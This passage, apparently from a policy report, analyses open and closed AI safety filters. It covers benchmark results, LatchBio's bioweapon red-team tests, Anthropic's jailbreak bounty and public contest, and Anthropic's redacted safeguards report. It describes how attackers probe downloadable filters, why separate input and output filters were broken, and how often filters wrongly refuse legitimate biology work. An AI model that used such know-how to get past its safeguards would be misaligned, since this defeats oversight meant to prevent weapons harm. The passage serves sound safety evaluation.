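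The connection is less clear for Meta. It has built Llama Guard 4 into its Llama Moderations API for outside developers, but does not say in the model card which filters screen its own assistant. Inan and colleagues stressed that the labelling for the first version was separate from Meta's red-teaming of production models. This let Meta release the filter without exposing what its testers had learned about its products, but it also means tests of Llama Guard may reveal little about those products.

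### Independent comparisons

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared both families with other filters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, did the work in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose own filters were among those tested. It says that it carried out the analysis independently. Each filter judged the same 7,232 user messages from three open datasets:

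- WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 messages, some of them synthetic and some written by people.
- ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real messages, about 7 per cent of them toxic.
- XSTest supplied 450 messages, many of them harmless questions containing words that often appear in dangerous ones.

Artificial Analysis gave the three F1 scores equal weight and presented the results in charts. Its written conclusions named no single best filter, because some caught more harm but also blocked more harmless messages. It tested no chatbot answers, so the comparison covers only half of what these filters do. The comparison is persuasive despite NVIDIA's involvement because Artificial Analysis published every instruction it gave the filters. Since the datasets are public and nearly all the filters can be downloaded, a sceptic can repeat most of the work.

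Those instructions matter most for gpt-oss-safeguard. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduced a competing filter, notes that OpenAI's model has no default policy, so the AprielGuard team wrote one for their comparison. Artificial Analysis wrote another. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which also introduced a competitor, used a policy adapted from the labelling standards for its own training data, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 71.5 and 90.8 per cent on seven sets of chatbot answers. Each tester's results therefore depend on its policy as well as on the filter.

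Researchers also disagree about which error matters more. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ran 14 filters on 79,331 samples and treated recall as the critical measure, considering missed harmful content worse than a false alarm. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97 per cent of the harmful samples, ahead of the much larger Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers filters for text, images and sound, warns that a filter can earn a high safety score by blocking indiscriminately.

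### Thirty-three threats and forty ordinary tasks

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a study by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, shows why that warning matters. It tested six filters on 33 red-team tasks with a hidden biological danger and 40 legitimate research tasks. Each filter judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The last row of the table is an imaginary filter, added for comparison.

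| Filter | Threats caught (of 33) | Legitimate tasks refused (of 40) | Correct verdicts (of 73) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 | 37 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| A filter that accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The counts for Nemotron come from LatchBio's percentages for the two kinds of task. By those counts, about 52 per cent of its verdicts were correct, but LatchBio gives an overall figure of roughly 28 per cent, which must be a mistake or a different measure.

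Llama Guard 4 caught 76 per cent of the threats but also refused 55 per cent of the legitimate work. With so few tasks, the gap could be due to chance. A chi-squared test suggests that a filter unable to tell threats from legitimate work would still produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. The filter's stated reasons also raised doubts. It applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and three times to real threats, and it labelled an Ebola diagnostic test as "Code Interpreter Abuse".

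LatchBio could learn more about gpt-oss-safeguard because the filter outputs its reasoning. That reasoning usually covered the right issue and often mentioned that the work was dual-use, but the filter still found nothing wrong in 84 per cent of the red-team trials. An engineer can act on that finding, whereas a score of 37 out of 73 alone would not have shown the cause.

The test was hard, and LatchBio acknowledges that some of the filters weren't built for it. Its staff pasted long genetic sequences into the messages, and one of the smaller filters sometimes responded with gibberish. The results are good evidence that these filters can't protect a biology service on their own, but they don't show how well the filters detect ordinary abuse.

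### Familiar questions and new ones

Publishing a test allows anyone to repeat it, but it also lets developers train on the questions, deliberately or not. Young (2025) tried to measure this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using ten open filters and 1,445 prompts. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0 per cent of the prompts from public sources and 33.8 per cent of 145 new ones. Every filter in the comparison was less accurate on the new prompts, by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points.

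The 57-point drop may have occurred because the filter was trained on the public questions, or because the new prompts were harder, since Young designed them around attacks he expected to succeed. At least one of his published examples also looks like an ordinary question about security, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable decisions. The paper also needs some care because the sources in its table add up to 1,545 prompts. Even so, the drop is too large to dismiss, and a buyer would be wise to test a filter on private questions before relying on its published score.

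### Practising in private

The main argument against releasing a filter is that attackers can practise on it unseen. People run gpt-oss-safeguard on equipment they control, not through ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, so OpenAI can't watch for attacks or ban anyone. An attacker also learns more from each attempt than a chatbot user would, because anyone with the weights can measure precisely how a change in wording affects the verdict. Meta asks for a legal name and date of birth before someone downloads Llama Guard, but it can't watch what they do with it afterwards.

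Open release is also permanent. ROOST, a non-profit group that worked with OpenAI on the launch, welcomed this in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, calling the model a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That protects a small forum from losing its filter when a supplier changes its plans. But a developer can't remove a flaw from copies that people have already downloaded. Meta invites reports of vulnerabilities and says it will look into improving future versions, which help only the operators who install them.

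The danger is greatest for an operator who uses the released version unchanged, because the attacker then has an exact copy of the filter. Operators can retrain the filter on their own data or, with gpt-oss-safeguard, keep their policy private. A private policy probably helps only a little, because most policies on biological weapons forbid similar things.

The risk to closed products depends on how often an attack that works on an open filter also works on a closed one. Young tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts, and 291 of the prompts (about 20 per cent) were each misjudged by at least seven filters. Filters from different companies therefore seem to share some weaknesses, although several of the ten were so poor that many of these overlaps would have occurred even without shared weaknesses. Young left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters because the companies' terms of service restrict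 adversarial testing, so his study doesn't show how often attacks carry over to closed filters. Criminals can ignore those terms and test the closed filters themselves. OpenAI could measure how often attacks carry over between gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner, since it has both, but its technical report doesn't include that figure.

On present evidence, the case for releasing filters seems stronger for general moderation than for biological weapons. A forum that wants to remove harassment benefits greatly from a free filter it can inspect, and an occasional miss does limited damage. With biological weapons, one reliable way to evade the filter could lead to serious harm, and LatchBio's results suggest that the open filters offer little protection to offset that risk.

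### Why a poor open score does not favour closed filters

LatchBio's table contains no secret filters, so it can't show whether they are better than the downloadable ones. In an earlier study, LatchBio found that the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine biology questions more often than red-team questions. LatchBio could not tell whether the filters or some other safeguard caused the refusals.

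Comparisons by the developers are also inconclusive, because filters tend to do best on their maker's definition of harm. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's test set, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service, but on OpenAI's set it scored 0.847 to the service's 0.856. Meta said it left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results because they follow different policies.

A product may still be safe even if one of its filters scores low. LatchBio tested only the screening of incoming messages. In a real product, the model might refuse a request that the filter missed, or a second filter might block the answer. But these safeguards help less if they miss the same requests as the first filter, and a tester can measure that overlap only by running the whole system.

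## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a published method and a public contest

In early 2025 Anthropic published the design of a filter system, reported how paid testers had attacked it, and then let the public attack a version for a week. The filters stayed on Anthropic's servers, so outsiders could test the whole system but not download any part of it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method and first results in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Like OpenAI, they worried most about universal jailbreaks, in this case for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

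### From written rules to two filters

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filters should block and what they should allow. In the published example, on chemical weapons, the harmful part covers obtaining, making and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, while the harmless part includes school chemistry, household cleaners and many subjects unrelated to chemistry. Training data based on the harmless part improved attack detection by over 40 per cent, probably because a filter that raises fewer false alarms can use a stricter threshold.

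Anthropic turned the rules into filters in five steps.

1. A helpful-only model, which is a version of Claude without refusal training, wrote questions covering the constitution's categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed any refusals, which would have spoiled the training data.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the prototype, a model also invented new attacks.
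4. Engineers added harmless text from contractors, which spared them from using customers' chats.
5. They trained one language model on this data as an input filter and another as an output filter.

The output filter has to work while Claude's answer is appearing on the user's screen. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If *s*ₜ is the filter's own score after token *t*, the estimate used in training is

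*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. At the start each score counts separately, which keeps the training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts, which matches real use, because one high score is enough to stop the answer for good. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the filter acted too late to prevent harmful text in 117 cases.

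### What Anthropic withheld

These disclosures reach level 5 in the disclosure table and a little of level 6, since the paper prints the full instructions given to the input filter. Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they left out certain details "to preserve system security", but they don't list them. The paper omits the weights, training data and numerical thresholds. It also omits the constitution for the prototype that the paid testers attacked, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

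The paper explains that the team set the thresholds for its later filters to catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. A competent engineer could build a similar filter from this description but could not repeat Anthropic's measurements. Security is a plausible reason for withholding the threshold values, but the weights are also commercially valuable, and the footnote doesn't separate the two motives.

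### Ten questions for invited testers

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). It received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and had at least three blocked by the filters. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for finding one method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

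Anthropic compared answers with those of a helpful-only model to decide which were harmful enough to count. For each question, a language model made a rubric of the key details that commonly appeared in the helpful-only answers. Another model then gave a tester's answer points for the details it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. This method distinguishes a full set of instructions from a vague reply, which counting refusals would not do. But answers could score well by resembling what Claude would have written, whether or not that was correct, and Sharma and colleagues concede that the method had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions.

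None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at the pass mark, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as a helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful testers mainly exploited weaknesses in the marking.

The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimated range. The team counted periods of activity in the usage logs and adjusted the total using a survey of testers, which gave a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the testers may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the whole range.

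The prototype refused about 44 per cent of Claude's ordinary traffic, a severe practical defect. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but a fault in the surrounding software had let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a jailbreak because the filter itself had worked. That is fair in a study of filters, but a customer would still have received the text. Like this fault, the flaw in Clipper lay outside the part that the reviewers had approved.

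The authors also try to estimate from these results how much the filters reduce risk. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that an attacker completes a step 95 per cent of the time with full details and 50 per cent with half the details. Using the best tester's results, the authors assume that the filters let through full details for 60 per cent of steps and half the details for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8 per cent, to 0.77⁵⁰, about two in a million.

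Sharma and colleagues call this model illustrative, and its results change greatly if the attacker can retry each failed step once with the same odds. The chance of completing all 50 steps then becomes about 88 per cent without filters and 7 per cent with them, so the filters reduce the risk by a factor of about 13 instead of about 36,000.

### The automated test and the costs

For the automated test, Anthropic used newer and smaller filters that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the work, describes 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, some designed to get around filters. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. A jailbreak counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful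 ones, which was a lower threshold than in the human test. The lower threshold made the test harder for the filters, but using a fixed set of prompts made it easier, because the prompts couldn't react to a refusal as a person would.

The new filters caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. They also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Chemists would have noticed the refusals more than most users, because the filters blocked a further 3.4 per cent of harmless chemistry questions from real chats and 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in a difficult graduate-level test.

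The best security result and the smallest increase in refusals therefore come from different filters. The prototype that withstood the human testers refused 44 per cent of traffic, while the filters that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate were tested against synthetic attacks. Sharma and colleagues make this clear, but a reader who remembers only the two headline figures could easily attribute both to the same system.

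### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a filtered version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader told contestants whether each answer passed. Anthropic later reported a total of 13,960 users, but based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one question. Those 339 users spent about 3,700 hours on the contest and had more than 300,000 chats.

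Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. On 9 February Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced that somebody had done so but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reported. Four days later Anthropic announced that four contestants had passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It judged another method borderline because the contestant had to supply parts of one answer and alter the method for some questions. The four shared $55,000.

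Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that everyone who finished the contest needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. It also notes that the contest filters were not the ones in Anthropic's products.

The rubric scores in the same source show that the pass marks were uneven. To pass, contestants needed only 42 per cent of the average helpful-only score on the sixth question but 91 per cent on the second. Anthropic concluded that the helpful-only scores were "consistently much higher" than those of the jailbreaks. This was true of seven questions, but on the second the successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only model 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that contestants moved on as soon as they passed, so their scores don't show how much more they could have extracted.

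### What an hours-to-break figure measures

An hours-to-break figure estimates how much work particular people needed to defeat a particular filter. The contest's mean of 50 hours covers only the four who finished, not the 335 who didn't. All the participants together spent 3,700 hours, or about 925 for each of the four complete passes, and produced one universal jailbreak. The 33-hour minimum is more relevant to a company worried about one very capable attacker. The contest's length also limits the figure, because nobody working alone could record a 200-hour break in a 168-hour week.

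Whether testers find a jailbreak depends heavily on their skill. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several later versions of the filters. For one version, people in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts' success appears only in a footnote, so someone who read just the main text would think that version stronger than it was.

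Prizes affect how long people persist and when they stop. Anthropic did not announce the contest prizes until the third day. It offered $10,000 for the first complete pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak. In the earlier programme, invited testers could collect their money once the answers they obtained had half the detail of a helpful-only answer, so they had little reason to seek more detailed ones.

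Fifty hours probably understates the work a lone attacker would face. Feedback from the grader shortened the contestants' search, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it to get through the sixth question. A real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory instead, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the contest filters unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate the most persistent users and retrain the filters.

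The choice of questions matters too. In the invited test, only four reports included a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 did for the easiest. The figure applies to the first person who finds a method. Someone who copies it has much less work to do but may still need time, since contestants who had already passed seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth.

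### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues also reported further attacks on the original design, which had separate input and output filters. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, each of which drew answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. Four drew answers to all eight, and took an average of 27 hours to find by the testers' own estimates. That is well below the contest's 50 hours, but the filters, the questions and the way of counting hours were all different.

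The paper groups the attacks into two families and traces much of the problem to filters that judged the question and the answer separately. The attacks also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, and another reduced it to 49 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

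The new design merges the two filters into an "exchange classifier". This was more robust but took 50 per cent more computation to run, so the team added a first stage that needs less computation, as in Astra's two-stage monitor. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes the numbers Claude computes internally while writing, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

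The probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5 per cent. A larger filter then scores those, and the system combines the scores:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(filter)

The combination works well because the two make different mistakes. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost of filters (original = 100) | Traffic refused |
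| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is beyond doubt, but the improvement in security is less certain. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk jailbreak in the final system, after 30 hours. If the final system were as easy to break per attempt as the original, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Before the last two rounds, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave testers sample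 questions with their rubrics. The extra money and information should have helped the attackers, so the later systems may be more secure than their jailbreak rates suggest. The new questions could have made the systems look either more or less secure.

Anthropic also reported an 87 per cent drop in refusals, comparing the final system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points from early 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the older system in the table, which refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

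Anthropic's 2025 prototype came through testing with no universal jailbreaks, although CNAS (2026), an American think tank on security policy, described January 2026 as the first time the company's approach had done so. The January 2026 version was tested for fewer hours, but it was the first to achieve this result with a filter that customers could tolerate.

### How long the evidence lasted

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported an automated method that defeated the original system.

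Some of the published evidence had become outdated long before that. The finding that no tester had a universal jailbreak was a good guide to the technique's strength for about ten days, until Anthropic confirmed the winning entry in its contest. The finding still holds for the prototype the testers attacked, because the contestants attacked a different filter, but nobody was going to deploy a prototype that refused 44 per cent of requests. The contest's figure of 50 hours remained useful for about a year. It measured the skilled human labour an attack required, which matters much less once software can search for attacks.

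The description of the method has stayed useful longer. Anthropic had disclosed that the first version used separate input and output filters, so outsiders could understand in 2026 why it failed and judge whether the new design addressed the cause. Cunningham and colleagues also published the successor at the International Conference on Learning Representations, where reviewers could assess the reasoning but not attack the filters.

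Anthropic published the count of 13 high-risk jailbreaks together with the design that replaced the weakened system. Withholding the details until then gave attackers less information, but it also left outsiders, for most of 2025, with a week-long contest as their best numerical evidence. That contest had produced one universal jailbreak, while Anthropic's testers were finding more.

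## Anthropic's redacted safeguards report of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters built using the Constitutional Classifiers method, and published a 25-page safeguards report explaining why it considered the protection sufficient. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required this assessment under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) rules. Under those rules, safeguards must withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need the ASL-3 rules and was applying them as a precaution.

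The document is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic first defined "robust" as having identified the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It declined to quantify the remaining risk because nobody had real-world statistics to base an estimate on.

Anthropic argues that someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would need an AI model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. To keep getting answers past the filters, that person would need a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic says that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it can close them quickly, so the attacker would rarely have one for long enough.

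### Does an attacker need weeks of help?

The rest of the report's argument depends on the claim that an attacker needs prolonged help, but there is little public evidence for it. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but kept the details of its threat models internal. It concedes that a novice might instead quickly get a good plan from the model and carry it out alone, but it "provisionally excluded" that possibility from its main analysis as less likely.

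An experiment in the report's last appendix gives some reason to worry about short periods of help. Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which measures how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a filtered model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists marked the plans.

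People using the helpful-only model did significantly better than those using the jailbroken model and those with only the internet. The jailbreak group did not do significantly better than the internet-only group. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had made the model's answers much worse, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

The result is encouraging about the filters, but each group had only eight participants. A trial of this size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit would lift an average participant above about 93 per cent of the comparison group, so the trial may have missed useful help from the jailbreak. However, Anthropic gave the jailbreak group a third day because of early technical problems, which should have made a benefit easier to see.

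The helpful-only model improved people's plans within 16 hours, spread over two days. A written plan is far from a weapon, and most of the difficulty may come later in the laboratory, but the trial suggests that a brief gap in the safeguards could help an attacker.

### Filters that the contestants never attacked

Anthropic's main evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find came from its invited testing and public contest in early 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that the deployed system might be less robust than the contest suggested, because its filters were smaller than the ones people had attacked and had a lower target for false positives. A smaller model is generally less accurate, and a filter that must raise fewer false alarms usually has to let more doubtful messages through.

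Anthropic tried to close the gap by testing "release candidates", the versions it was considering for the product. It counted a test question as blocked if the filters stopped either the question or the model's answer.

| Test material | Blocked by the release candidate | What limits the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge | 64.6% | The set leaves out the most dangerous questions |
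| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% | The set excludes some clearly hazardous material |
| Questions from an internal biology uplift trial | 100% | Outsiders cannot see the questions |
| 25 harmful biology questions, rewritten with known jailbreaks into 10,000 prompts | 99.7% | The prompts use only known methods |
| Jailbreaks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier bounty testing | 98.3% | The attackers could not adapt to the new filters |

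The scores of 64.6 and 72.3 per cent are nearly impossible to interpret. Anthropic did not expect or want to block every question in those two sets, but readers can't tell which ones it meant to allow, so they can't tell whether an unblocked question was a mistake.

The most useful comparison is in the last row, because Anthropic ran the same attacks against the older filters that had withstood the invited testers. The older filters blocked 93.1 per cent, so the release candidate let through about a quarter as many attacks, despite its smaller size. This is decent evidence that changing the filters did no great harm. But Anthropic had collected the attacks against an early version of the system, and if it also trained the new filters on attacks from that programme, they had an advantage that they would not have against new attacks.

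People attacked the release candidates too. Anthropic says that they found "several" working methods, most of which produced poor answers, and that it had remedies for all of them. It doesn't give the number of testers, hours or successes. The detailed figures therefore describe filters that customers never used, and there are only a sentence or two about the released ones. SecureBio now has a rule against this mismatch in its own testing, and examines models with their safeguards included, in a form as close as possible to the one that customers will get.

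### How quickly Anthropic could close a jailbreak

To test how quickly it could repair its safeguards, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the invited testing and split them in half by date. It asked language models to write variations on the attacks in the earlier half and trained a filter on them. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though releasing it to customers could take days.

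The repair raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought it could fix this with more harmless training examples. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the later attacks came from the same programme as the earlier ones, and people who share a target and a set of questions tend to try similar things. Anthropic expected some attacks to need new kinds of defence and take weeks or months to repair.

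From this evidence, Anthropic estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Over a 90-day project, an attacker would then have such a jailbreak for 9 to 18 days, or fewer. If each repair takes five days, effective jailbreaks must appear at least 50 days apart on average for one to be available only one day in ten. Anthropic could have checked this interval against its own records, but the public report has no count of how often jailbreaks appeared.

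The report covers other routes more briefly. An attacker might find a jailbreak alone, buy one, exploit a customer whom Anthropic had exempted from the filters, or steal the model. Anthropic calls each unlikely. It reasons that the many people hunting for bounties would probably find a lone attacker's jailbreak first.

### What Anthropic removed

The public version opens with three grounds for redaction. Anthropic left out proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". As a result, a reader cannot check several things that matter to the argument:

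- whether an attacker really needs weeks of help, because the threat models are internal;
- how the deployed filters trade missed attacks against false alarms, because Anthropic gives neither their thresholds nor their false positive rate on ordinary traffic;
- how severe the jailbreaks in the final round of testing were, and how long they took to find;
- how many customers Anthropic exempted from the filters, and how strictly it vetted them;
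- whether the same safeguards apply when customers reach Claude through another company's platform, which Anthropic documented internally and kept back "for confidentiality reasons".

Anthropic rarely says which reason for redaction applies to which omission. Apart from two entries in an appendix, the public text does not show where material was removed. A detailed threat model could plainly help someone planning an attack, and industry groups have worried about this for some time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three levels of access to such material, partly because reports on biological risk can draw attention to the methods they describe. It is harder to see how a false positive rate would help an attacker.

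The exclusion of preliminary analyses is the most troubling of the three grounds. Unfinished work can mislead, but Anthropic still published its account of the uplift trial under the heading "Preliminary Results", and those results were favourable to the safeguards. Anthropic may have had no unfavourable preliminary results, but readers can't tell, because the same rule lets the company publish some and withhold others.

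### Turning hours into risk

Anthropic's report can be judged against the AI Security Institute's principles, in which the institute asks developers to take five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The report at least partly addresses each step, and it includes a promise to reassess at least once a year and to act within 30 days on any change that seriously weakened its argument. It is weakest on outside scrutiny. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence, but the public version of the report describes only outsiders attacking the filters, not anyone outside Anthropic assessing the argument.

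The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide, in which an imaginary developer converts red-teaming results into an estimate of harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

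The expected harm in a year is

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of people who attempt an attack, *D* is the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer works out *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the harm that the product adds.

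Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker can use *Q* answers a day, then *r* answers from an unprotected assistant take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the attacker also spends time *E*(*r*) getting past them, so that

*p*(protected, at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, at *r*/*Q*)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later, and some attackers give up first.

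Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people a year try to make a weapon, and each needs 60 answers to have a 10 per cent chance of success. At two answers a day, an unprotected assistant provides those answers in 30 days. Eight of the ten would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. If safeguards add another 30 days, and only two people would persist for 60, the number falls to 0.2. Without any assistant, reaching the same odds takes 90 days and one person would persist, so the number is 0.1. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 0.7 for the unprotected one.

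Anthropic's contest gives a rough idea of the real delay. The mean of 50 hours for eight questions is about six working days. If the contestants' jailbreaks had then worked on every other question, the delay would hardly matter to someone already prepared to spend months on a weapon. But if each further question took three hours, the shortest time anyone needed for the eighth, 60 answers would take about 206 hours, or 26 working days, which is close to the delay in the example. On these assumptions, the 50-hour mean matters less than how much work each new question takes. Eight questions are too few to establish that, and the contest filters were not the deployed ones.

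Clymer and colleagues make the last point a formal requirement. Their safety case includes the claim that the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong. In their example, the two differ only in how often the developer repairs flaws. Anthropic could not have made this claim about its contest filters, and its own list of limitations suggests that the deployed filters might be weaker than the ones tested.

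They also require the developer to keep testing after release and to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a sudden universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit. The method works badly for attacks that take only a few days, so, like Anthropic's, it depends on attacks being slow.

Clymer and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about whether such numbers are worth having. Anthropic held that confident figures for this risk were not yet feasible. Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case uses a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions, but they think an uncertain model is usually better than none. The total may well be too uncertain to trust. The model would still be useful because a developer using it has to write down how many people it expects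 to try to misuse the chatbot and how much delay would stop them, and outside experts could then dispute each figure separately.

### Comparing one company with another

A standard for one document does not make several companies' documents comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, makes seven recommendations for this. Developers should:

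1. report results on shared tests, with a breakdown by type of biological risk and the false positive rate on harmless prompts;
2. report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do;
3. assess each major version of the product separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms;
4. specify how the safeguards will tighten as models give more biological help;
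5. report how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge;
6. give vetted researchers access to more capable versions;
7. add oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

Anthropic's report does fairly well on the second item, since it covers both the effort of finding a jailbreak and the quality of the resulting answers, but poorly on the first and third. With the missing figures, a customer could have compared Claude's safeguards with a competitor's.

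Zach Stein-Perlman of the blog AI Lab Watch attempted such a comparison without them in 2025. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities and now relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. He thought that OpenAI and "especially Anthropic" had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence, though neither had a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing and had not even said that it used filters to block harmful answers. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them. It also claimed that its model refused nearly all harmful requests even without filters, which Stein-Perlman doubted because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards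 to be narrow.

The replies didn't address his ranking. One reader said Claude had cut off a conversation about a fictional galactic empire mid-sentence, apparently because the story involved genetic engineering. Another pointed out that the filters, not the model, end a chat that way. The exchange is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows how outsiders learn about false alarms when companies don't publish how often they happen.

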